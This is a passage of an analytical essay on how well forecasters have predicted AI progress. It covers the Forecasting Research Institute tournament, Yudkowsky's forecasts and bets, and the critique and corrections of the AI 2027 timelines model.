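By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

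| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

AI systems reached the gold standard at the Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students, in July 2025. (Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had also published forecasts of this.)

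Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one projecting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

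The formulas had an advantage, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicts more of the same will always do well on such questions, but it will fail when there is an abrupt change, which is what people worried about AI most want to forecast. Still, an organization can't claim much for its forecasters' judgment if a simple formula would have done as well.

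The institute also checked whether accuracy on these questions correlated with estimates of long-run risk. All the correlations were close to zero, so the tournament doesn't support the claim that better forecasters gave either lower or higher estimates than others did.

### Why 65 to 1 is not the right reading

The four AI results favor the experts, but not decisively. If the outcomes were independent, one could multiply the ratios in the table and get about 65 to 1. A reader who started with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress would then be more than 98% sure that the experts' views were better.

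However, the outcomes were closely related, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on exams, mathematics and reading. Anyone who learned that one score had risen sharply should have expected the same of the others.

A simple model shows how much it matters whether the four results are treated as independent. In the model, AI progress is either fast or slow, and each result has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow. The superforecasters' average probability of 9.7% then implies that they gave fast progress a chance of about 6%, and the experts' average of 24.6% implies about 26%. The chance of seeing all four results is 0.8⁴, or 41%, if progress is fast, and almost zero if it is slow. The overall probability of all four is therefore about 2.6% for the superforecasters and 10.7% for the experts, a ratio of roughly 4 to 1. Treating the results as independent,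 and so raising the ratio of the averages to the fourth power, would have given 41 to 1.

More benchmarks would hardly help, because they could show only that progress was fast, which the experts had considered about four times as likely as the superforecasters had. A reader who started with equal trust in both groups would then be about 80% sure that the experts had the better view of AI progress, which is useful to know but far from 98%.

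The experts' advantage on the AI questions may have come from a general tendency to expect fast progress in the technology they work on, rather than from understanding AI. On green technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Different experts answered the climate and AI questions, but both groups may have shared the tendency to expect fast progress.

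Even the experts gave each of the four AI results less than a 50% chance. An organization whose 2022 forecasts were close to either group's median would have been surprised by all four.

### Other evidence on whether accuracy carries over

Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the organizers chose questions that would resolve soon and that specialists thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. In this reply to Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme events, they concede that nobody had tested superforecasters on rare disasters and that there were good statistical reasons to expect their advantage to fall toward zero as events became rarer.

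Testing these forecasts would take many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a set of events a 0.38% chance and another gives each a 3% chance, as the two groups did for extinction, and none of the events happens. The record would favor the lower figure by 20 to 1 only after 113 independent questions.

Few studies have examined longer-range forecasts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored judgments that specialists and other well-informed people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage to begin with. If AI followed the same pattern, the experts' better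 performance on the benchmarks would slightly support their longer-range forecasts of AI progress. But the arrival of AGI has no precedent, unlike nuclear proliferation, which moves slowly and has decades of history to draw on.

AI researchers' forecasts can also be checked, using a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Levermore (2023) took 32 narrow tasks from it, such as transcribing speech as well as a person, and judged that AI had managed 10 of them by early 2023. The researchers' answers implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. They would have scored worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two thirds as long, which suggests they were right about the overall pace in those years. Levermore had to use his own judgment on whether AI had managed some of the tasks, and thought the true number could be anywhere from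 7 to 15.

The same survey also shows that accuracy on short-range forecasts does not guarantee accuracy on long-range ones. The median date by which the researchers gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051, 35 years after the survey. AI reached the gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad nine years after the survey. The wording of a question could also move the researchers' long-range answers by decades, so there is little point in checking whether those answers are accurate to within a few years.

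Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting site Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed the results after 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They did worse than on the site's other numerical questions, so their skill carried over to AI only partly. Their forecasts were about as accurate two years ahead as they were less than one year ahead, which is mildly encouraging, but forecasts for 2100 look much further ahead than two years.

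The most recent of these tests covers people with much shorter timelines. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, where they predicted a best score of 40% and the actual best was 40.7%. They greatly underestimated revenue, expecting a combined annual total of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the figure was $30.4 billion. People with timelines ending by 2030 were about as accurate as those with longer ones, just as accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to views on long-run risk. Cotra came third, which is some evidence of her skill at forecasting over one year but doesn't vindicate the estimate of algorithmic progress in her 2020 report.

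None of these studies shows that skill at short-range questions is useless over longer periods. The participants may all have been skilled enough that the remaining differences between them were mostly luck, in which case those differences wouldn't correlate with anything. But a critic can't assume that the skill carries over and then use that assumption to discredit an organization's estimate for 2070 or 2100.

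### How much distance from the median matters

Carlsmith's original 5% was about thirteen times the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, but less than twice the AI experts' median, so a critic can call it alarmist or ordinary depending on which group they compare it with. Metaculus users, whose forecasts also have a good record, gave 1.9% at about the same time. Carlsmith's figure covers permanent loss of control by 2070 as well as extinction, and this difference alone could account for a good part of the thirteenfold gap.

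The experts' median isn't a neutral benchmark either. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament's report that readers quoted in response to the announcement. Many people in that movement already considered AI a serious danger. The median might have been quite different if the institute had recruited more experts from outside it.

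A large ratio between two very small probabilities may mean little. When the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the wording would affect experts and superforecasters much less. But even an effect a thousandth as large would shift their answers by a factor of a thousand, far more than the factor of eight between 0.38% and 3%.

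The confidence intervals that the institute publishes show how precisely the tournament measured the median participant's opinion. They don't show how much participants disagreed, or how uncertain each of them was. Critics should therefore be careful about rejecting an organization's estimate because it falls outside one of these narrow intervals. The organization may still agree with a large minority of the forecasters.

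An estimate's distance from the median is more useful for finding the premise in dispute. In its 2023 project with skeptics and concerned experts, the Forecasting Research Institute traced the disagreement partly to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to the danger. An organization that puts the risk at 20% but shares the skeptics' answers to all four has probably made a mistake somewhere. If it rejects one of those answers, it should be able to give a reason that critics can examine. An organization that can't say where it differs from either group has done poor work even if its number turns out to be right. So has one that cites the superforecasters as authorities without mentioning how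 they did on the AI benchmarks.

The comparison will become more informative in 2030, when the next large set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The institute's panel of AI experts, who forecast AI progress repeatedly, should supply more such questions. Critics will learn most from those on which the two groups' forecasts are far apart and neither is close to zero.

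## The forecasting record of MIRI's founder

Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of underestimating the risk from AI, and his critics say that he greatly overestimates it. In 2000 he founded what became MIRI, a small nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI from killing everyone. In April 2022 he published an essay urging people to "die with dignity", which many readers took to mean that he considered human extinction from AI virtually certain.

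It is only partly fair to treat Yudkowsky's estimates as MIRI's, as people usually do because he is its founder and best-known writer. Soares, who ran MIRI in 2021, also gave a very high figure. But in 2017 MIRI reported that its researchers had no consensus on timelines, and that together they gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by 2035.

### Garfinkel's argument

Two months after the essay appeared, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's opinion too much weight. These were his main examples:

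| Date | What Yudkowsky expected | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology by 2010, leading by default to human extinction | Wrong |
| 2001 | His own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power would have a key insight, and its AI would soon take over the world | Unresolved, but progress has required enormous amounts of computing power and data |
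| Early 2010s | Roughly a 50% chance of doom from AI | Unresolved |

The 2008 forecast comes from Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more than Yudkowsky did. Hanson's view fits the record better so far, though he also praised CYC, a project that now looks like a dead end.

The 50% estimate is the most relevant example, because Garfinkel judges it by the arguments Yudkowsky had at the time. He thinks they had large gaps, especially because they assumed that AI would leap very suddenly from modest to overwhelming ability, which many researchers later doubted. One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the arguments never depended on whether the leap took a week or four years.

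Even if Garfinkel is right about the gaps, an estimate of 50% doesn't require much confidence in a sudden leap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would kill everyone with 80% probability after a sudden leap and 20% after gradual progress. Someone who thinks the two equally likely would estimate the risk at 50%. An estimate near 100% is much harder to reach. Even if a sudden leap were 90% likely and always fatal, and the risk after gradual progress stayed at 20%, the total would be only 92%. Critics therefore have a better case against Yudkowsky's near-certainty in 2022 than against his earlier 50%.

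Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on AI risk. He did not claim to have shown that either figure was false, and he encouraged people to read Yudkowsky's arguments. His own estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits.

Suppose a reader puts the risk of doom at 5% and then hears that Yudkowsky thinks doom is nearly certain. If he is three times as likely to say this when doom is coming as when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 14%. If he is equally likely to say it in both cases, she should stay at 5%. Even a terrible forecasting record gives her no reason to go lower, unless she had relied on him to reach 5%.

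### Replies to Garfinkel

Garfinkel called his own examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. But a list of errors can't show overconfidence by itself. A perfectly calibrated person who made forty predictions with 85% confidence would still get about six wrong, enough to fill a list like Garfinkel's.

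Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to criticizing an adult for a high-school essay. Garfinkel answered that few people that age found an organization to prevent the disaster they predict, and that the prediction closely resembled the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022. The forecast seems to deserve a little weight. It is still part of his record, but a person who has changed his methods is less likely to repeat the mistake. Garfinkel had not seen Yudkowsky draw any lesson from it, but in his 2021 critique of Cotra's report, Yudkowsky mentioned a "teenaged futurist" who had expected a nanotechnological war before 2015, and admitted that this younger self was plainly wrong.

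Another commenter, evidently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's most important success. Yudkowsky had recognized the danger from AI early, and much of the effective altruism movement came to agree with him over the following decade. Ngo thought most other people lacked a mixed record only because they had never made large claims. For someone breaking new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but suggested correcting for that, for example by cutting a 90% estimate to 45%, while still giving his general outlook a lot of weight.

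Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from having reliable probabilities. Another commenter showed why the probabilities can matter a great deal. Preventing pandemics that could end humanity helps only if AI doesn't end humanity anyway. If AI doom is 99.99% likely, which is roughly what the commenter took Yudkowsky to believe, there is one chance in 10,000 that this work matters, compared with one in two if doom is 50% likely.

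Ngo's reply gives a good reason to read Yudkowsky but only weakly supports his estimate. Many people in the movement also learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky, so their agreement partly reflects his influence and isn't independent evidence that he was right. Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not done enough to support its conclusion about deference.

### What a fair record would need

A fair assessment would start from a complete list of Yudkowsky's forecasts, or from a sample that someone drew without knowing how they turned out. Each forecast would need a date, a probability and a clear rule for deciding whether it came true. Most of his don't have these. A 2001 document, for example, gave the date as "probably around 2008 or 2010" and called it "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. If "probably" meant 55%, the Brier penalty for being wrong is 0.30, and if it meant 95%,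 0.90.

The assessment would also need a comparison group. Garfinkel's conclusion compares Yudkowsky with other people who know the subject, but Garfinkel did not examine anyone else's forecasts. Some of those people may have no record to examine. Jotto999 (2022) had warned about that problem a month before Garfinkel's post, in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*.

A complete list of Yudkowsky's errors would also include cases where he underestimated AI. Commenting on a post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), he said that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016. One was that DeepMind's AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the other was that Donald Trump would not become president.

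### The Olympiad forecasts

At least one of Yudkowsky's AI forecasts included a numerical probability and has a known outcome. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%, which he later treated as exactly 16%.

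Yudkowsky and Christiano had left the deadline for an AI to win gold somewhat unclear. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025, while his own 8% estimate was for an AI built before that summer's contest. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold standard. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes the announcement as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

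The outcome favors Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which Christiano had described in advance as one "bit" of credit. If no AI had succeeded, the result would have favored Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally might now give Yudkowsky two thirds of her trust. Christiano thought a much smaller shift would also be reasonable, because neither of them had spent long on the question.

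Yudkowsky's 16% was well above the superforecasters' estimate in the 2022 tournament and nearly twice the experts', but he still thought a gold medal was unlikely. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received. One commenter on Christiano's post said 30% on intuition alone. Measured by likelihood ratio, the result favors that commenter over Yudkowsky by almost as much as it favors Yudkowsky over Christiano.

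The two men disagree more broadly about how AI will transform the world. Christiano expects fast but fairly continuous change, visible in the economy well before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky expects life to look fairly normal until a sudden break. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He did not think the medal would be much evidence about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete, because few people had been working on automated proofs.

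Yudkowsky had named other events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Those would be better tests, but their outcomes may not be known for a long time. The Olympiad result also has almost no bearing on whether advanced AI would kill people, which is the estimate Garfinkel questioned.

### A bet on the end of the world

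Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan concerns extinction. In January 2017 Caplan paid him $100. If AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander read this as even odds of extinction by 2030, "albeit not totally seriously".

The bet implies even odds only if one ignores interest. If Yudkowsky could invest the $100 at 2% above inflation, it would grow to about $129 by 2030, and the bet would break even at a 35% chance of doom. The economist Scott Sumner commented that the bet was really just a loan, since a mortgage wouldn't have to be repaid after the world ended either. Caplan calculated that his terms amount to a real interest rate of about 5.5% a year. Anyone who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to do so, however likely they think doom is.

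Yudkowsky's stated motive for the bet was the two men's betting records, not interest. Caplan had won all his public bets and Yudkowsky had been losing his, so Yudkowsky joked that he could exploit this by betting Caplan that the world would end. He said the bet did not necessarily express a strong view, but that readers might infer something from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

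The world's survival until 2030 would favor a forecaster who gave doom a 1% chance over one who gave it 50% by about 2 to 1, the same small amount as the Olympiad result. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that a second person, Greg Colburn, has taken $250 and will owe $500 on the same date. Colburn must repay twice what he received in under four years, which is far too expensive for an ordinary loan, so his acceptance is better evidence of what he believes.

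### Kindergarten and the year 2037

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that AGI would probably take surprisingly long from there. He added that parents conceiving that day "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A child conceived then would start kindergarten around September 2028.

In the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one commenter took "a fair chance" to mean 50% and, combining the remark with the Caplan bet, inferred that Yudkowsky's median was between 2028 and 2030. The commenter guessed that Cotra in 2020 would have given about 2056 for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself. The commenter counted Yudkowsky's forecast as better if such an AI arrives before 2037 and Cotra's as better if it arrives later. Giving arrival by 2037 a 55% chance, the commenter considered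 Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

The commenter didn't explain the choice of 2037. The midpoint between 2029 and 2056 is about 2042, but 2037 is roughly the year that would make both forecasts wrong by the same factor. Counting from 2022, the wait would be 15 years, about twice the 7 years implied by Yudkowsky and a little under half the 34 years attributed to Cotra.

Any single dividing line hides how much each of them would gain or lose, which depends on the rest of their probabilities. Cotra published hers, including about 15% for transformative AI by 2036. Yudkowsky did not, and a median of 2029 is compatible with a wide range of views about 2036. The table shows two possibilities, treating the two events as the same:

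| Yudkowsky's probability by 2036 (assumed) | If the AI arrives by then | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Favors him by 4 to 1 | Favors Cotra by about 2 to 1 |
| 95% | Favors him by about 6 to 1 | Favors Cotra by 17 to 1 |

The comparison also favors Yudkowsky in one respect. His bet and his remark were about people dying, but the commenter scores only the arrival of an AI that could kill them. If that AI arrived in 2029 and harmed nobody, Yudkowsky would win the comparison even though the disaster he predicted had not happened.

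### Jokes and "I don't know"

The same commenter acknowledged that both forecasts were partly jokes, but didn't want to reward people for joking when others write hundred-page reports. Another participant objected, correctly, that what Yudkowsky believed is a question of fact and has nothing to do with what he deserves. A joke is weak evidence of a belief, and it doesn't contain a probability precise enough to score. People should decide how much weight to give it before the outcome is known. Otherwise, Yudkowsky's admirers could count the kindergarten remark as a success if disaster strikes in 2028 and dismiss it as a joke if it doesn't, and his critics could do the reverse.

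Yudkowsky replied that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things. He said he had told Cotra that neither of them knew, and had called her timelines too long only because people insist that critics say in which direction an estimate is wrong.

On a yes-or-no question, "I don't know" might reasonably count as 50%, but a date has no obvious equivalent. Someone in 2022 who thought every year until 2050 equally likely would have a median of 2036, and extending the range to 2100 would move the median to 2061. So a person who says only "I don't know" can't be scored and can't claim to have beaten the people who gave dates.

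Yudkowsky called Cotra's timelines too long, which committed him to a median before 2050, and in his 2021 critique he admitted that his behavior suggested a median "well before 2050". If transformative AI arrives in 2035, he deserves some credit for saying it would come sooner than Cotra estimated. How much is unclear, because a 52% chance by 2050 would have been consistent with his first claim and is hardly different from Cotra's own figure.

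A person can also be nearly certain that something will happen without knowing when, as people are about their own deaths. But near-certainty that AI will kill everyone is a probability estimate close to 100%, and Yudkowsky has to defend it even if he declines to give a date.

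## The AI 2027 timelines model and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a forecast with a date, a probability and a stated method, which few of Yudkowsky's forecasts have. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. It also released the code for the model behind the date. Eleven weeks later an outside critic published a long list of faults in the model, several of which its makers accepted.

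The title "AI 2027" misled some readers. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, but a long tail of later dates makes a forecast's median later than its most likely year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Kokotajlo later moved his median to 2028, in significant part because of the timelines model.

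### How the model produced a date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". A company with one could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the best engineer. The agents have to write the code for experiments but not decide which ones are worth running.

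The simpler of their two methods extends a trend METR had measured. METR gave AI systems software tasks and recorded how long skilled people needed for the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The best public system in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of working time, and Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Both assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months for the latest part of that period.

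Ten work-years is 20,000 hours, so getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take 73 months and end in 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day projects. On that trend, the doublings take 37 months, about half as long, and end in 2028.

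The model adds a few months for making the coder fast and cheap, then shortens the estimated time to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. A simulation draws values for most of these inputs from wide ranges. Lifland's median from this method was August 2027.

Lifland and Jurkovic both preferred a second method. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the estimated months needed to close each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. Lifland's median from this method was December 2028. After allowing for what the models left out, he settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028.

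Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 2033 in the same document. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* presents their reasons, including the difficulty of dividing a project among a team of agents. It also warns that forecasting inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The critic writes under the name titotal and is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrated on the steepening curve, and a reader can check the main point with a calculator. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

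T × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a months.

As n grows, this approaches T/a. With 4.5 months and 10%, the limit is 45 months. The curve therefore completes infinitely many doublings by about the end of 2028, wherever it starts and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. Here is the time to reach ten work-years from three starting points:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
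|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the AI 2027 timelines model, making the first AI system sixty billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by thirteen years if the trend is constant and by eight months if it steepens.

A Reddit user ran the actual simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date stayed in 2026, but the median moved to 2035, because more than half of the simulated runs don't use the steepening curve. The full model was therefore more sensitive to the starting horizon than the curve alone. Lifland also replied, reasonably, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of a steepening trend, since the argument for such a trend is about long tasks.

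A more practical problem is that the date depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each is 5% shorter, reaching ten work-years takes 51 months, and if each is 15% shorter, it takes 28 months. Lifland and Jurkovic fixed the figure at 10% and gave no evidence for choosing it over nearby values.

METR had only eleven measurements, too few to show which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two steepening curves, each with three parameters, and both matched the data closely. By 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each of which could be defended with a plausible argument about which data to trust. Depending on the curve, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from 2026 to the mid-2030s, or never.

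Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the trend was steepening partly because companies were releasing models sooner after training them than they used to. But shorter delays would make progress in public models look faster than the underlying progress, which weakened the case for a steepening trend. They agreed to drop the argument.

### Where the write-up and the code disagreed

The write-up described fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal found no use of this curve in the code. Each forecaster had instead entered his own range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first accused the write-up of omitting these ranges, then found them in a table and apologized. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed the ranges. Still, a reader could easily have thought that the date came directly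 from the data rather than from a forecaster's judgment after looking at the data.

The AI 2027 graph that most people saw didn't come from the timelines model. It showed time horizons rising along a steepening curve. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted new AI systems on versions of the graph and described the results as weak evidence for their forecast. When Lifland ran the simulation and kept only the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, their curves looked different from the graph, and he agreed that it did not represent them.

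titotal also ran the model backward. The code has AI assistance speeding up research by a growing factor, and in reverse it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

This turned out to be a symptom of a bug, which Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed in December 2025. They had meant the amount by which AI's research speedup exceeds 1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole speedup grow exponentially. Suppose AI speeds up research 1.1 times today and will speed it up 8.5 times once there is a superhuman coder. The excess over 1 then grows from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway there the speedup should be 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87. The code instead gave 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. The intended formula never falls below 1 for past dates, so it would have passed titotal's test. Fixing the bug moves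 the model's median by about nine months.

### The reply, and which errors changed the answer

Lifland replied the same day, for himself and Kokotajlo. They thanked titotal, promised to correct several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 "a serious possibility" and thought it had been reasonable to publish a model with this level of polish. At first they wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would. When they replied, they had not had time to look closely at the section on research speedups, which contained the clue to the bug.

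The known faults differ greatly in how much they matter to the date. Peter Johnson, who had sent Lifland comments before titotal's critique appeared, prompted the correction in the first row of this table:

| Fault in the April 2025 model | Effect of correcting it on the median |
|---|---|
| Too little allowance for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later in the first method, 8 in the second |
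| Wrong formula for research speedups | About 9 months |
| No uncertainty about the 10% | 1 month later |
| RE-Bench curve described but not used in the code | None |
| Public graph not drawn from the model | None |

When Lifland replaced the fixed 10%, which titotal called crazy, with a range, the median hardly changed, but the choice of a steepening curve affects it a great deal. The last two faults don't change the date, but they give readers less reason to trust it, because they made the forecast look more closely tied to data than it was.

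After the May 2025 corrections, Lifland's models still put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25% to 40%. He thought the figure would stay above 10% even for someone who rejected the inherent steepening but accepted the rest. titotal did not offer an alternative date, and showing that a model can't support a forecast doesn't show that the event is unlikely.

The defense of publishing the model is also fairly good. Lifland called it the "least bad" one available, and nobody could have found these faults if he had kept the code private. But the best available model can still be too poor to rely on, and titotal had seen people base life decisions on this one. The page carried no plain warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" until December 2025.

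### Whether the model produced the belief

In the discussion after the critique, one reader complained that the technical details were free parameters that the forecasters had tuned to match their intuitions. Another replied that the model was a way to check that an existing picture of the future did not contradict known trends, and that nobody should have read it as the source of the dates.

An audit that shows a model is unsound removes the reason for a belief only if the model produced that belief. If the model just illustrates the belief, critics have to challenge the intuitions behind it, and the published model is no longer evidence for those intuitions.

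Kokotajlo faced the same question over his version of Cotra's biological anchors model. He had changed each input to what he thought was more correct and got a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. In the December 2025 argument about Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield either date, he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had shifted his intuitions and not the reverse, though he found this hard to untangle. He readily agreed that intuition plays a central part in his forecasts and said he would say so more loudly in future.

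Yudkowsky is right that a method yielding both 2030 and 2050 provides little evidence for either date. But the method does narrow the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Cotra from when AI will arrive to how much computation a transformative model would need. Kokotajlo's estimate of that was much lower than Cotra's.

One can partly test whether a model drives someone's belief by checking how much the belief changes when the model's output does. The AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, and *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the new one put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to around late 2029, so he evidently gave the model some weight, but far from full weight.

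### Grading the 2025 predictions

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's many figures for 2025 with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted. The average over categories was about 0.65. Averaging over individual predictions gave 0.75, but they thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. One exception was the gap between leading American companies, which they put at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario.

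In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead revised the pace to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation, so the new estimate isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

This is a much better record than most forecasters offer, but the forecasters graded themselves, and the test was fairly easy. They made their 2025 predictions in the spring of 2025. One skeptical reader expected much the same technical progress as the scenario until the start of 2027, when, as the reader understood it, AI research no longer requires people. Progress at 0.75 times the scenario's pace in 2025 can't show whether AI will reach that point. The method also assumes that if progress on benchmarks is 25% slower than predicted, everything that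 follows will be 25% slower too.

### Revisions through November 2026

The forecasters have repeatedly changed their dates and have also changed the milestones they forecast. An automated coder, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, is a somewhat weaker milestone than a superhuman coder. A superhuman AI researcher, which can replace a company's entire human research staff, is a stronger one.

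| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2030 (Lifland) and 2028 (Jurkovic) |
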